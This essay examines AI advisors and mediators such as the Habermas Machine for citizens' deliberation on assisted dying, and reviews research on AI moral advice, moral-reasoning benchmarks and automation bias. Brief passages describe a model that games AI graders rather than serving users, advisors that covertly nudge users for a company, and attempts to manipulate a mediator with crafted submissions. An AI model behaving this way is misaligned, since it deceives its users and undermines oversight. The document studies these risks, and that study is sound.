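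An advisor that "drops anchor" keeps to the user's original values and may treat a sincere change of mind as weakness, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she said last, including her excuses. Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. The advisor can't overrule her, but when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, it asks for more justification and doesn't revise its understanding of her values until she has given some.

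This seems sensible for a person trying to keep to a diet. It fits a citizens' convention less well, because the organisers invite witnesses partly so that members can change their minds. A member who changes her mind after hearing a dying man testify may not have an argument ready. If her advisor asks her for more justification than it asks of a colleague who ignored the testimony, it will favour the opinions members arrived with. A fairer version would also ask members whose views had not changed after months of evidence to explain why.

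People may be more willing to hear disagreement from such an advisor than one might expect. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third recommended the opposite option but argued from the participant's values.

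Participants most often wanted to consult the third advisor. They chose it 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more than the one that matched them on both counts. This preference weakened when they imagined using the advisors for new tasks, and they became more likely to want no advisor at all. They wanted none 12% of the time when they would only consult the AI and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

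The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option a participant's values favoured, but did not assume she would choose it. Some people who picked the dissenting advisor may therefore have agreed with its conclusion. The dilemmas were also far milder than assisted dying. But the result gives some support to the middle position, since participants often wanted something from an advisor other than confirmation of the expected answer.

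### A mediator that drafts common ground

Even if each member of an assembly had her own excellent AI advisor, they would still have to agree on one law. Lara and Deckers doubt that advisors built on different values would bring their users closer together. An AI mediator works directly on the group's disagreement.

The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities presented in 2024. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. They built it from Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old. If five members of an assembly used it to discuss who should qualify for assisted dying, it would work like this:

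1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing a short paragraph with her opinion and reasons.
2. One model combines the paragraphs into many candidate statements.
3. A second model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the leading candidates go to the members.
5. The members rank these themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
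6. The machine uses the criticisms to write new statements. The members rank those, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about fifteen minutes per question. To see how the voting rule finds a compromise, suppose there are three drafts: one that lifts the ban only for terminally ill people, one that lifts it for anyone with lasting and unbearable suffering, and one that keeps the ban and pays for better palliative care.

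| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Unbearable suffering | Terminal illness | Keep the ban |
| Two | Keep the ban | Terminal illness | Unbearable suffering |
| One | Terminal illness | Keep the ban | Unbearable suffering |

Only one member ranks the terminal-illness draft first, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two. A rule such as the Schulze method would select it, because such rules pick the draft that wins every head-to-head comparison if there is one.

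The experiments involved 5,734 British adults. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group liked their statements best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view. The machine did modestly better than motivated amateurs, which gives little evidence of how it would compare with the professional facilitators and writers at the French convention.

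The machine also left groups somewhat less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and a group that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in about every five discussions. It did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It seemed to rise similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

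Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36%. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The participants' reports are the most interesting result for process ownership. In 60% of rounds, they said their view had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written themselves. The machine may have put their thoughts into better words, or they may have let it do some of their thinking. Defending the statement to someone it would disadvantage would have helped show which had happened, but the procedure did not ask them to do this.

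Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. In three weekly one-hour sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion across the groups showed some sign of moving in a common direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts. If five members wrongly believed that doctors can predict death to within a month, it could produce a well-written statement based on that mistake, and all five could endorse it.

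Later work has mostly made the claims for mediation more specific. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports two live studies, with 894 adults in total, in which an AI facilitator was told to stay neutral on contested motions. Participants' agreement with the motions rose by only 0.15 on a five-point scale in each study, and discussion alone might account for some of that. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites research in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join AI-facilitated deliberation, although they had not seen any of the AI's work.

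### Who writes the options

In the invented example, the terminal-illness draft wins only if the machine writes it. If the machine doesn't write it, members have to choose between the other two drafts, and keeping the ban wins by three votes to two. The country gets a different law even though nobody's opinion has changed and every vote is free.

The voting rule matters too. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that several rules for combining preferences were tried in an earlier version of the machine. One gave everybody's preferences equal weight, while another considered only the person who disliked the statement most. Under the second rule, if one member thought all assisted dying wrong in principle, her objection would determine what the group statement could contain. Tessler and colleagues see the rule as something people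 can inspect and adjust, which is an advantage over a chatbot that simply writes a summary. But choosing the rule is itself a value question, and members would have to answer it before they could use the machine to help with others.

There is also some doubt about whether a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation as free communication. Tessler and colleagues had already pointed out in their 2024 paper that a group statement can reflect the range of opinions in the group rather than a single view. In an assembly, a clear account of why 23% of members opposed the law may be more useful to Parliament than a sentence that everyone can accept.

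In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) suspect that some consensus statements win support because they are vague enough to obscure disagreement. In the invented example, a fourth draft that read "the law should treat dying people with compassion and protect the vulnerable" might be everyone's first choice, but a doctor would have no idea from it whom she could help.

Lazar and Manuali's main objection is that these experiments leave out the power differences found in real politics. The participants have little at stake and talk politely about questions that mostly don't affect them directly, and almost any method of deliberation would look good under those conditions. In real politics, some groups have far more money and influence than others, and their interests conflict. Churches, hospitals and patients' groups would all have reasons to influence a mediator whose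 statement might become law, and someone might try to manipulate it with a carefully written submission. Those who lost couldn't inspect how it had reached its result, whereas anyone can understand losing a vote. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions. They would rather use the models to help citizens find information, follow arguments and read complicated documents, such as a bill on assisted dying, in language they understand.

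This objection is stronger against using a mediator in a parliament than in a citizens' convention. A convention chosen by lot is meant to resemble a jury, so its members would discuss the issue under conditions fairly close to those of the experiments. The complaint about opacity also applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, which uses a known voting rule and lets people rank the finalists themselves, though how it writes the drafts remains opaque. An assembly could reduce this problem by using mediators from several developers, publishing the drafts that each one rejected, and letting members add their own drafts to the ballot.

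These measures would all fail if people could not tell that an AI was serving someone else. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could program an advisor to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. They suggest certification and a rule that the advisor must justify each recommendation in detail. Lazar and Manuali add that when many people summarise public submissions, their different biases tend to cancel out, but a single model may repeat the same bias every time.

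### What two developers ask of their models

Most people who want help with a value question will use a general-purpose AI, so its developer has to decide how far the AI should press its own conclusions. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, treats ethics as an open inquiry and stresses people's independence of thought. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control first.

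Control over AI and independence of thought often go together, but a society can have one without the other. The power to switch off an AI, like a veto, doesn't give a parliament its own reasons for passing the laws the AI drafts. Process ownership therefore depends more on independence of thought, the aim that Anthropic describes, than on control. But society also needs control, because an AI that teaches moral reasoning very well could still be dangerous if nobody could stop it from acting on a mistaken conclusion.

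Treating ethics as an open inquiry also leaves a practical difficulty, because an AI that takes part may reach its own conclusions. A member of an assembly may ask it whether the law should cover a patient facing twenty years of pain. If it declines to answer, it may withhold the best argument she would ever hear, but if it answers at once, she may stop thinking about the question. It could ask for her view first and then give its own, along with the strongest case against its position, but she would still know the AI's view when she voted.

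## Are the AI's answers on values better, and who could tell?

An assembly member who learns an AI's view before she votes has to decide how much weight to give it. If the AI judges value questions much better than she does, she would be foolish to ignore its view, but it is hard to find out whether it does.

AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle whether it could also work out who should qualify for assisted dying. Hall and Myers (2026) write in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is solving extremely complex open problems "at a remarkable clip". Mathematicians can accept an AI's proof without trusting the AI because they can check the proof, but nobody can check its answer to a value question in the same way.

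### What a proof checker can check

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a proof passes and the formal statement means what people think it means, the result holds no matter who wrote the proof.

Philosophers can put arguments through Lean too. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype that he and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to supply philosophical judgment quickly enough to inform important decisions. It records the premises of each argument and how they support the conclusion, and it uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalised. Suppose someone gave it this one:

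1. The law should allow assisted dying whenever a person's claim to control her own death outweighs the risk that someone has pressured her.
2. For a patient facing twenty years of pain, it does outweigh that risk.
3. So the law should allow assisted dying for her.

Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows. But Archbishop Moth would reject the first premise, and a doctor who worries about greedy relatives might reject the second. Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can also treat the valid argument as a reason to doubt a premise. Formal checking would still help an assembly by catching bad inferences and showing members which premise they disagree about. But members are usually arguing about which premise is true, and formal checking can't settle that.

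Mathematics is an extreme case, but AI also does well in other fields where someone can score the result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Value questions are even harder to score than research papers, because later experiments may show whether a paper was right.

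How hard it is to check an answer to a value question depends on what "better" means. If the better answer is the one that all sides can accept, people can vote on it. If it is the one they would endorse after reflection, organisers could partly test it by having an AI predict what a citizens' jury will conclude after eight weeks of study, then comparing the prediction with the verdict. If the better answer is the truer one, any test must rely on somebody's moral judgment.

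Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a simpler version of the prediction test. Two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. Both models are now old, and the study compared them with people's immediate opinions, which may differ from their views after reflection.

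### How people rate AI moral advice

The most direct evidence comes from studies in which people rate moral advice without knowing who wrote it. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of human writers. However, the human writers were undergraduates, and the reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the result to the model's style.

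A harder test is to compare AI with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people recruited online to rate his advice and GPT-4o's. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that they rated the AI's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using twenty dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that its style would not give it an advantage.

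The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. They found Appiah's advice and the AI's about equally useful when they saw one piece at a time, but preferred the AI's 57% of the time when they saw both. The experts preferred the AI's 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison, so their true preference could be for either source.

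These studies measure how good advice seems to its readers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American it is wrong to assume that online raters who give a dilemma little thought are more reliable than Appiah, who has thought about it at length. A second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, gives this doubt some support. Participants chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time when they did not know its source and 46.8% when they did. The advice was the same, so something other than its quality must have affected their choices. The researchers also note that their raters judged substance and writing together.

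Academics and clergy found advice from a 2023 model about as useful as a leading ethicist's, which makes it hard to argue that AI moral advice is plainly incompetent. But readers of an advice column can often see that an answer is sensible and kind, and that isn't enough to judge a law, which may seem sensible and kind and still exclude the wrong patients.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how a model reasons about a moral dilemma, not whether people like its advice. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least twenty for each, and a second expert reviewed each set. The criteria carry weights from −3 to +3. For a dilemma about assisted dying, a model might gain points for noticing that relatives could pressure a patient and lose points for advising a doctor to break the law.

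The criteria are meant to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To check this, researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in thirty dilemmas, and the two sets received almost the same average score. This neutrality makes the test fairer, but it also means a model could score highly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, met the following shares of the criteria in their reasoning:

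| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the moral considerations | 53% | 32% to 69% |
| Reasoning clearly | 54% | 32% to 71% |
| Weighing the considerations against each other | 48% | 27% to 65% |
| Helping the person act | 50% | 27% to 71% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81% | 72% to 86% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations, which is mainly what legislators would need help with. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. An AI graded the responses, and it did not always agree with human experts about whether a response met a criterion.

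A model's score had almost no correlation with its results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. This suggests that moral reasoning doesn't simply improve along with other abilities, but the evidence is weak. With only fourteen models, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily appear as 0.2. The researchers also scored the models' written reasoning, or summaries of it for closed models. They suggest that larger models may have lost points because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

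The criteria also reflect the views of the people who wrote them, about 70% of whom were American or British. *MoReBench* reduces the influence of any one expert by having another review the criteria, but it can't remove assumptions that both share. The problem is easier to see in MedEthEx, an older system that learned medical ethics from the rulings of a single ethicist and could not learn from two who disagreed. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* concludes that such a system can only approximate the advice of the person who trained it.

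### Judging research without an answer key

Research on AI safety faces a similar problem, since nobody can be sure in advance which proposals will prove valuable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge such proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were strong and consistent. The team estimates that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

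The test has only 92 pairs. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so even the best result is only modest evidence of any ability. Also, a model that disagreed with the researchers might be right.

AI does much better at a related task where its work is scored. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments one at a time, learning from each result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the compute. Hall and Myers found a similar divide in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

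Choosing which question is worth studying seems closer to a value question than designing a good experiment does. But these are judgments about research, and a model that is bad at predicting what safety researchers will prefer might be good at ethics. The results mainly show that success on scored tasks does not guarantee good judgment on related tasks that aren't scored.

### What it would mean for an AI to be good at philosophy

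The philosopher Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics is hard to test even compared with other work that lacks an answer key. Someone who wants to train an AI to make long-range forecasts can at least grade its short-range ones. In ethics, people can find out how opinion has changed, but they can't infer from that whether it has improved.

Carlsmith thinks one job of philosophy is to extend concepts from familiar cases to new ones. Almost everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulation, for example, but it is less clear whether an emotional speech is, and harder still to say when the speaker is an AI that can predict how each listener will respond. There may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept. People might still want an AI to extend it as they would after reflection, even if how they would extend it depends on accidents of human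 psychology. Teaching an AI to do this might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

He divides the task into capability and disposition. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to understand how people would extend their concepts, but he is more worried about whether it would reason that way itself.

People can't always settle a value question by having the AI ask them. Suppose an AI foresees that an assembly will approve a clause on assisted dying if the AI describes the clause as protecting patients, and reject it if the AI describes it as restricting them. The AI's choice of words will decide the answer, so it needs to judge well which description is fair before it consults the assembly.

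In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer scientist Wei Dai raises the more basic worry that nobody knows what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Mathematicians can say exactly what a valid proof is, while philosophers often recognise a good argument without being able to explain in general what makes it good. Without such an account, developers have to train an AI on arguments that people find convincing, and the AI may become better at convincing people than at being right. Using a second AI to grade the first would raise a similar problem. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

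A natural reply is that nobody has verified human philosophers' methods either, yet people seem to know many things they can't verify. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example that stars continue to exist after they leave the observable universe. He argues that an AI could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know such things. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates, and expects later ones to surpass the best human philosophers. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, also expects AI to drive a significant portion of philosophical research. If an AI reasoned as well as the best philosophers on every test people could devise, it would seem arbitrary to trust it less.

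This reply works best on familiar questions. Philosophers have argued about assisted dying for decades, so people can compare an AI's arguments with the best human ones. It works less well on unprecedented questions, such as what people owe to digital minds. If two human philosophers agree on familiar cases, their shared psychology gives some reason to expect similar judgments on new ones. An AI might agree with them on familiar cases for quite different reasons, and so might judge new cases differently.

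Trusting an AI as much as the best philosophers would not give it much authority. The best philosophers disagree with one another about assisted dying, and no country lets one of them write its law. An AI as good as they are would deserve a careful hearing as an advisor. Handing value questions over to AIs would be justified only if they were reliably better than people at answering them.

### Climbing from human judges to better ones

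Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could build such AIs in stages. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agreed with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because it is usually easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. For example, many people can see that the philosopher Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it.

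The plan depends on that advantage holding at every stage, and AI may not have it. Together, *TASTE* and *TasteVal* suggest that models may be worse at recognising a good research proposal than at carrying out good research, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. Better reasoning might also not lead to a single answer. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. The AIs' views could then move further apart as their reasoning improves.

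### Testing methods on questions with answers

Bentham's Bulldog finds another plan more promising. It comes from Carl Shulman, who writes about the effects of advanced AI, and tries to avoid relying on anyone's philosophical judgment. It has three steps:

1. Train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different set of rules for forming beliefs. One might put more weight on intuitions, for example, and another on simple theories.
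2. See which AIs do best on questions with answers that people can check, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Ask the winners the questions that nobody can check, and trust their answers.

The plan assumes that the methods that work best on checkable questions also work best on questions that can't be checked. This is plausible for some faults in reasoning. People often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and this distorts both their forecasts and their moral judgments. Selecting AIs that forecast well would probably remove that bias from their moral judgments too.

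But an AI also needs values to start from, and the checkable questions may not test these. Suppose two AIs are equally good at estimating the chance that a request for assisted dying is sound, but one treats a wrongful death as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal and the other treats them as equally bad. If a request is 80% likely to be sound, the first AI will refuse it, because it needs to be more than 90% sure, and the second will approve it. Shulman's method gives us no way to choose between them, because they will tie on every factual test.

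Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. He hopes that training a superintelligence would also give it accurate intuitions. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them some philosophical insight as a side effect. But he also argues that evolution shaped people without regard to morality and left them with large moral blind spots. If he is right about that, the comparison suggests that selecting for one kind of success can produce good reasoners with bad values.

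The selection could even favour the wrong methods. In physics, it often works to prefer a simple theory and treat observations that don't fit it as errors. An AI that took this approach to ethics might adopt a simple theory such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and dismiss people's conviction that some ways of producing welfare are wrong. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper considers whether this is a side effect of making models better at logic, since calculations are easier to put into practice than respect for rights, or has other causes, such as the developers' own moral views.

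Researchers could test part of the assumption by selecting methods using only mathematics, then checking whether the winners also make better forecasts. If good methods carried over between such different fields, it would be more reasonable to expect them to help with ethics too. Researchers might also train AIs only on texts written before 1800 and see whether the best forecasters among them were more likely to condemn slavery. This second test would use a modern moral judgment as its answer key, so it could show that a method reaches a conclusion people now accept, but not that it would find moral errors people still make.

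People can test an AI's advice for consistency without knowing the right answer. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, a paper from the chatbot's early days, points out that a reliable advisor must give the same advice on the same issue. An assembly could describe one patient in several equivalent ways and see whether an AI's recommendation changed. If it did, members would know that at least one answer was wrong, though an AI that passed the test could still be consistently mistaken.

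### When neither option is better

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", which means that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her view conflicts with the argument so far, which depends on one option always being better, even if nobody can tell which.

Suppose one draft law limits assisted dying to people with a terminal illness, another allows it for anyone with unbearable suffering, and neither seems better. If they were equal, a small improvement to the first, such as a quicker appeal, would make it better than the second. But someone torn between them would probably still be torn afterwards. Chang would say such drafts are on a par.

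Chang thinks that people facing such a choice can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. A country might commit to being a place that protects its most vulnerable members, even if that means limiting others' freedom. It would not be discovering that this was the correct answer all along.

An AI advisor could still get the facts right, rule out drafts that are worse than both, and explain what each commitment would mean for patients. It would also have to recognise that the choice was hard. Suppose a wrongful death could reasonably count as anything from equally bad to nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and no ratio in that range is more reasonable than another. The advisor could then recommend approving any request that is more than 90% likely to be sound and refusing any that is less than 50% likely. Between these figures, it should tell people that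 the decision is up to them. An advisor that ranked every pair of options would be mistaken, however good its reasons sounded.

If Chang is right, an AI has no better answer to give when options are on a par, so people lose nothing in quality by choosing for themselves. This is a strong reason for people to keep such choices, but they first have to know which choices these are. Some philosophers think that choices seem hard only because people don't know enough. If so, a wiser advisor might show that one option is better. Chang's view also applies more easily to a person deciding how to live than to a parliament deciding for everyone, because a patient whom a strict law excludes has not shared in the majority's commitment to it.

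### Many copies of a few judges

Even if no single AI is a reliable judge, a group of them might be. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time, and the majority of a large enough group will almost never be wrong. But if they always make the same errors, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, whatever the size of the group. If they share one answer in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, a majority of even a thousand judges will be right only about 90% of the time.

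Copies of one model are far from independent. The business scholar Christian Terwiesch told Scientific American that a model can give ethical advice from several perspectives by adopting the personas of people as different as Mother Teresa and Barack Obama. This could help an assembly notice arguments it had missed. But the personas don't count as separate witnesses because, as Terwiesch says, all the advice comes from the same model.

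Models from different developers are more independent, but they learn from much of the same writing. N8 Programs (2026), in *Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, asked several models whether two prominent writers on AI risk believe that current AIs deserve moral consideration. Google's and OpenAI's models gave similar answers, which the author considers mistaken, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave a distinct one. This is one anecdote about a factual question. On ethics, *MoReBench* found that models were on average better at reasoning within Kantian and utilitarian theories than within virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. This may be because those two theories are prominent in academic writing. The finding is about how well models reason when told which theory to use, so it does not show that they all favour the same answers. But a vote among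 the models would not correct a shared weakness of this kind.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AIs on the questions where different models or methods converge. Convergence is good evidence when judges reach the same view independently, but weak evidence when they all learned it from the same books. Shulman's plan would help by giving AIs different rules for reasoning, but AIs trained on the same text could still share starting intuitions.

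People share errors too. A poll of Roman senators would have produced a large majority for slavery, and the members of the French convention all lived in one country and heard the same witnesses. But the convention's members had led different lives, and some may have nursed a dying parent or lived with a disability, and so noticed things that the others missed. An assembly that wanted this benefit from AI would need models with different training, not just different names. It could also ask its members to write down their own views before seeing any AI's answer, so that their judgments remained separate evidence.

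## Do people still decide for themselves once an AI has advised them?

Even members who write down their own views first will see the AI's answer before they vote. If most of them adopt it without much thought, the assembly still has the final say, but the decision is its own only in name. People who follow a recommendation may still have thought it through, though, so we need a standard for using advice well.

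### Adding a reason or replacing one

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two ways to treat an AI that is more reliable than its user. The user could let the AI's answer replace her own reasons, because if it is right more often than she is, any compromise between its answer and hers will make her less accurate. Or she could add the AI's answer to her own reasons and give it a lot of weight. Lange prefers the second approach because even a very reliable AI may have missed something the user knows, and its success may lead her to assume that it has already considered her reasons.

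In practice, Lange would have her defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- She has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not consider.

Lange writes about expert fields such as medical imaging. On value questions, at least two of his exceptions would almost always apply. For example, nobody has validated an AI on who should qualify for assisted dying, and excellent philosophers disagree about it. By his standard, a legislator should rarely defer to an AI on such a question, and should instead treat its recommendation as a reason to re-examine her own view.

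Weighing advice and just accepting it often lead to the same vote. In the earlier example where the AI is right 90% of the time and people 70%, the AI is right in about 79% of disagreements, so a member will usually side with it even if she weighs both answers carefully. But if she has unusually good reasons on one question and is justifiably 95% sure, her answer is still about 68% likely to be right after the AI disagrees, and she should keep it. A member who uses advice well might therefore follow it nearly always. To tell whether people are weighing the advice, researchers have to change it and see whether people notice.

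### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, reviews research on people and describes two kinds of error. People may act on bad advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine did not mention it. A legislator would make the second error if the AI did not mention how a draft law treated patients with dementia and she therefore never asked.

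Experimenters test for automation bias by giving people some wrong recommendations. Ideally, they also compare the results with those of people who had no advice, because otherwise the effect can look larger than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so part of each gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

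A 2025 trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with twenty hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. Half received recommendations with errors planted in three cases. They scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. But the others also had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that comes closer to answering this question. In that study, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below its baseline.

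In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above a 25% threshold, both before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports automation bias of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. The 560 include assessments where the AI agreed with the expert, so experts must have changed their answer in more than 7% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them.

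Some people resist bad advice much better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the West Point military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. The task matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on their own kind of work.

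A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

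Like the experts, members of a citizens' assembly take the task seriously and have weeks to study it, but they can't check an answer to a value question as a doctor can check a diagnosis. This could make them more likely to defer, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors, even on simple tasks, when doing so took extra work. If assembly members could adopt an AI's draft with one vote but had to write an amendment to change it, they might leave a bad clause in.

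### Advice that fits what people already think

People may also follow advice selectively. In two experiments on public decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They showed no automation bias, and it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

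This is a different problem from deference, because people accept or reject advice according to their own prejudices. A member who assumes that severe disability makes life not worth living might accept a recommendation to offer disabled patients assisted dying, and look for faults in a recommendation to exclude them. A veto would not help, since she would use it on the advice that most deserved her attention. If the recommendation matched her prejudice, she might also think that a neutral machine had confirmed it.

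### How far moral advice moves people

Researchers can advise some participants to choose an option and others to reject it, then compare the two groups' judgments. The difference measures the advice's influence whether or not the advice was good, so this method works for value questions, where researchers can't give advice that everyone agrees is wrong.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* used this method in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Participants judged whether it was right either to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, or to divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead. The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans and analysed the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Among those who knew that ChatGPT had advised them, 63% approved of pushing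 the stranger when it recommended doing so, compared with 25% when it advised against it.

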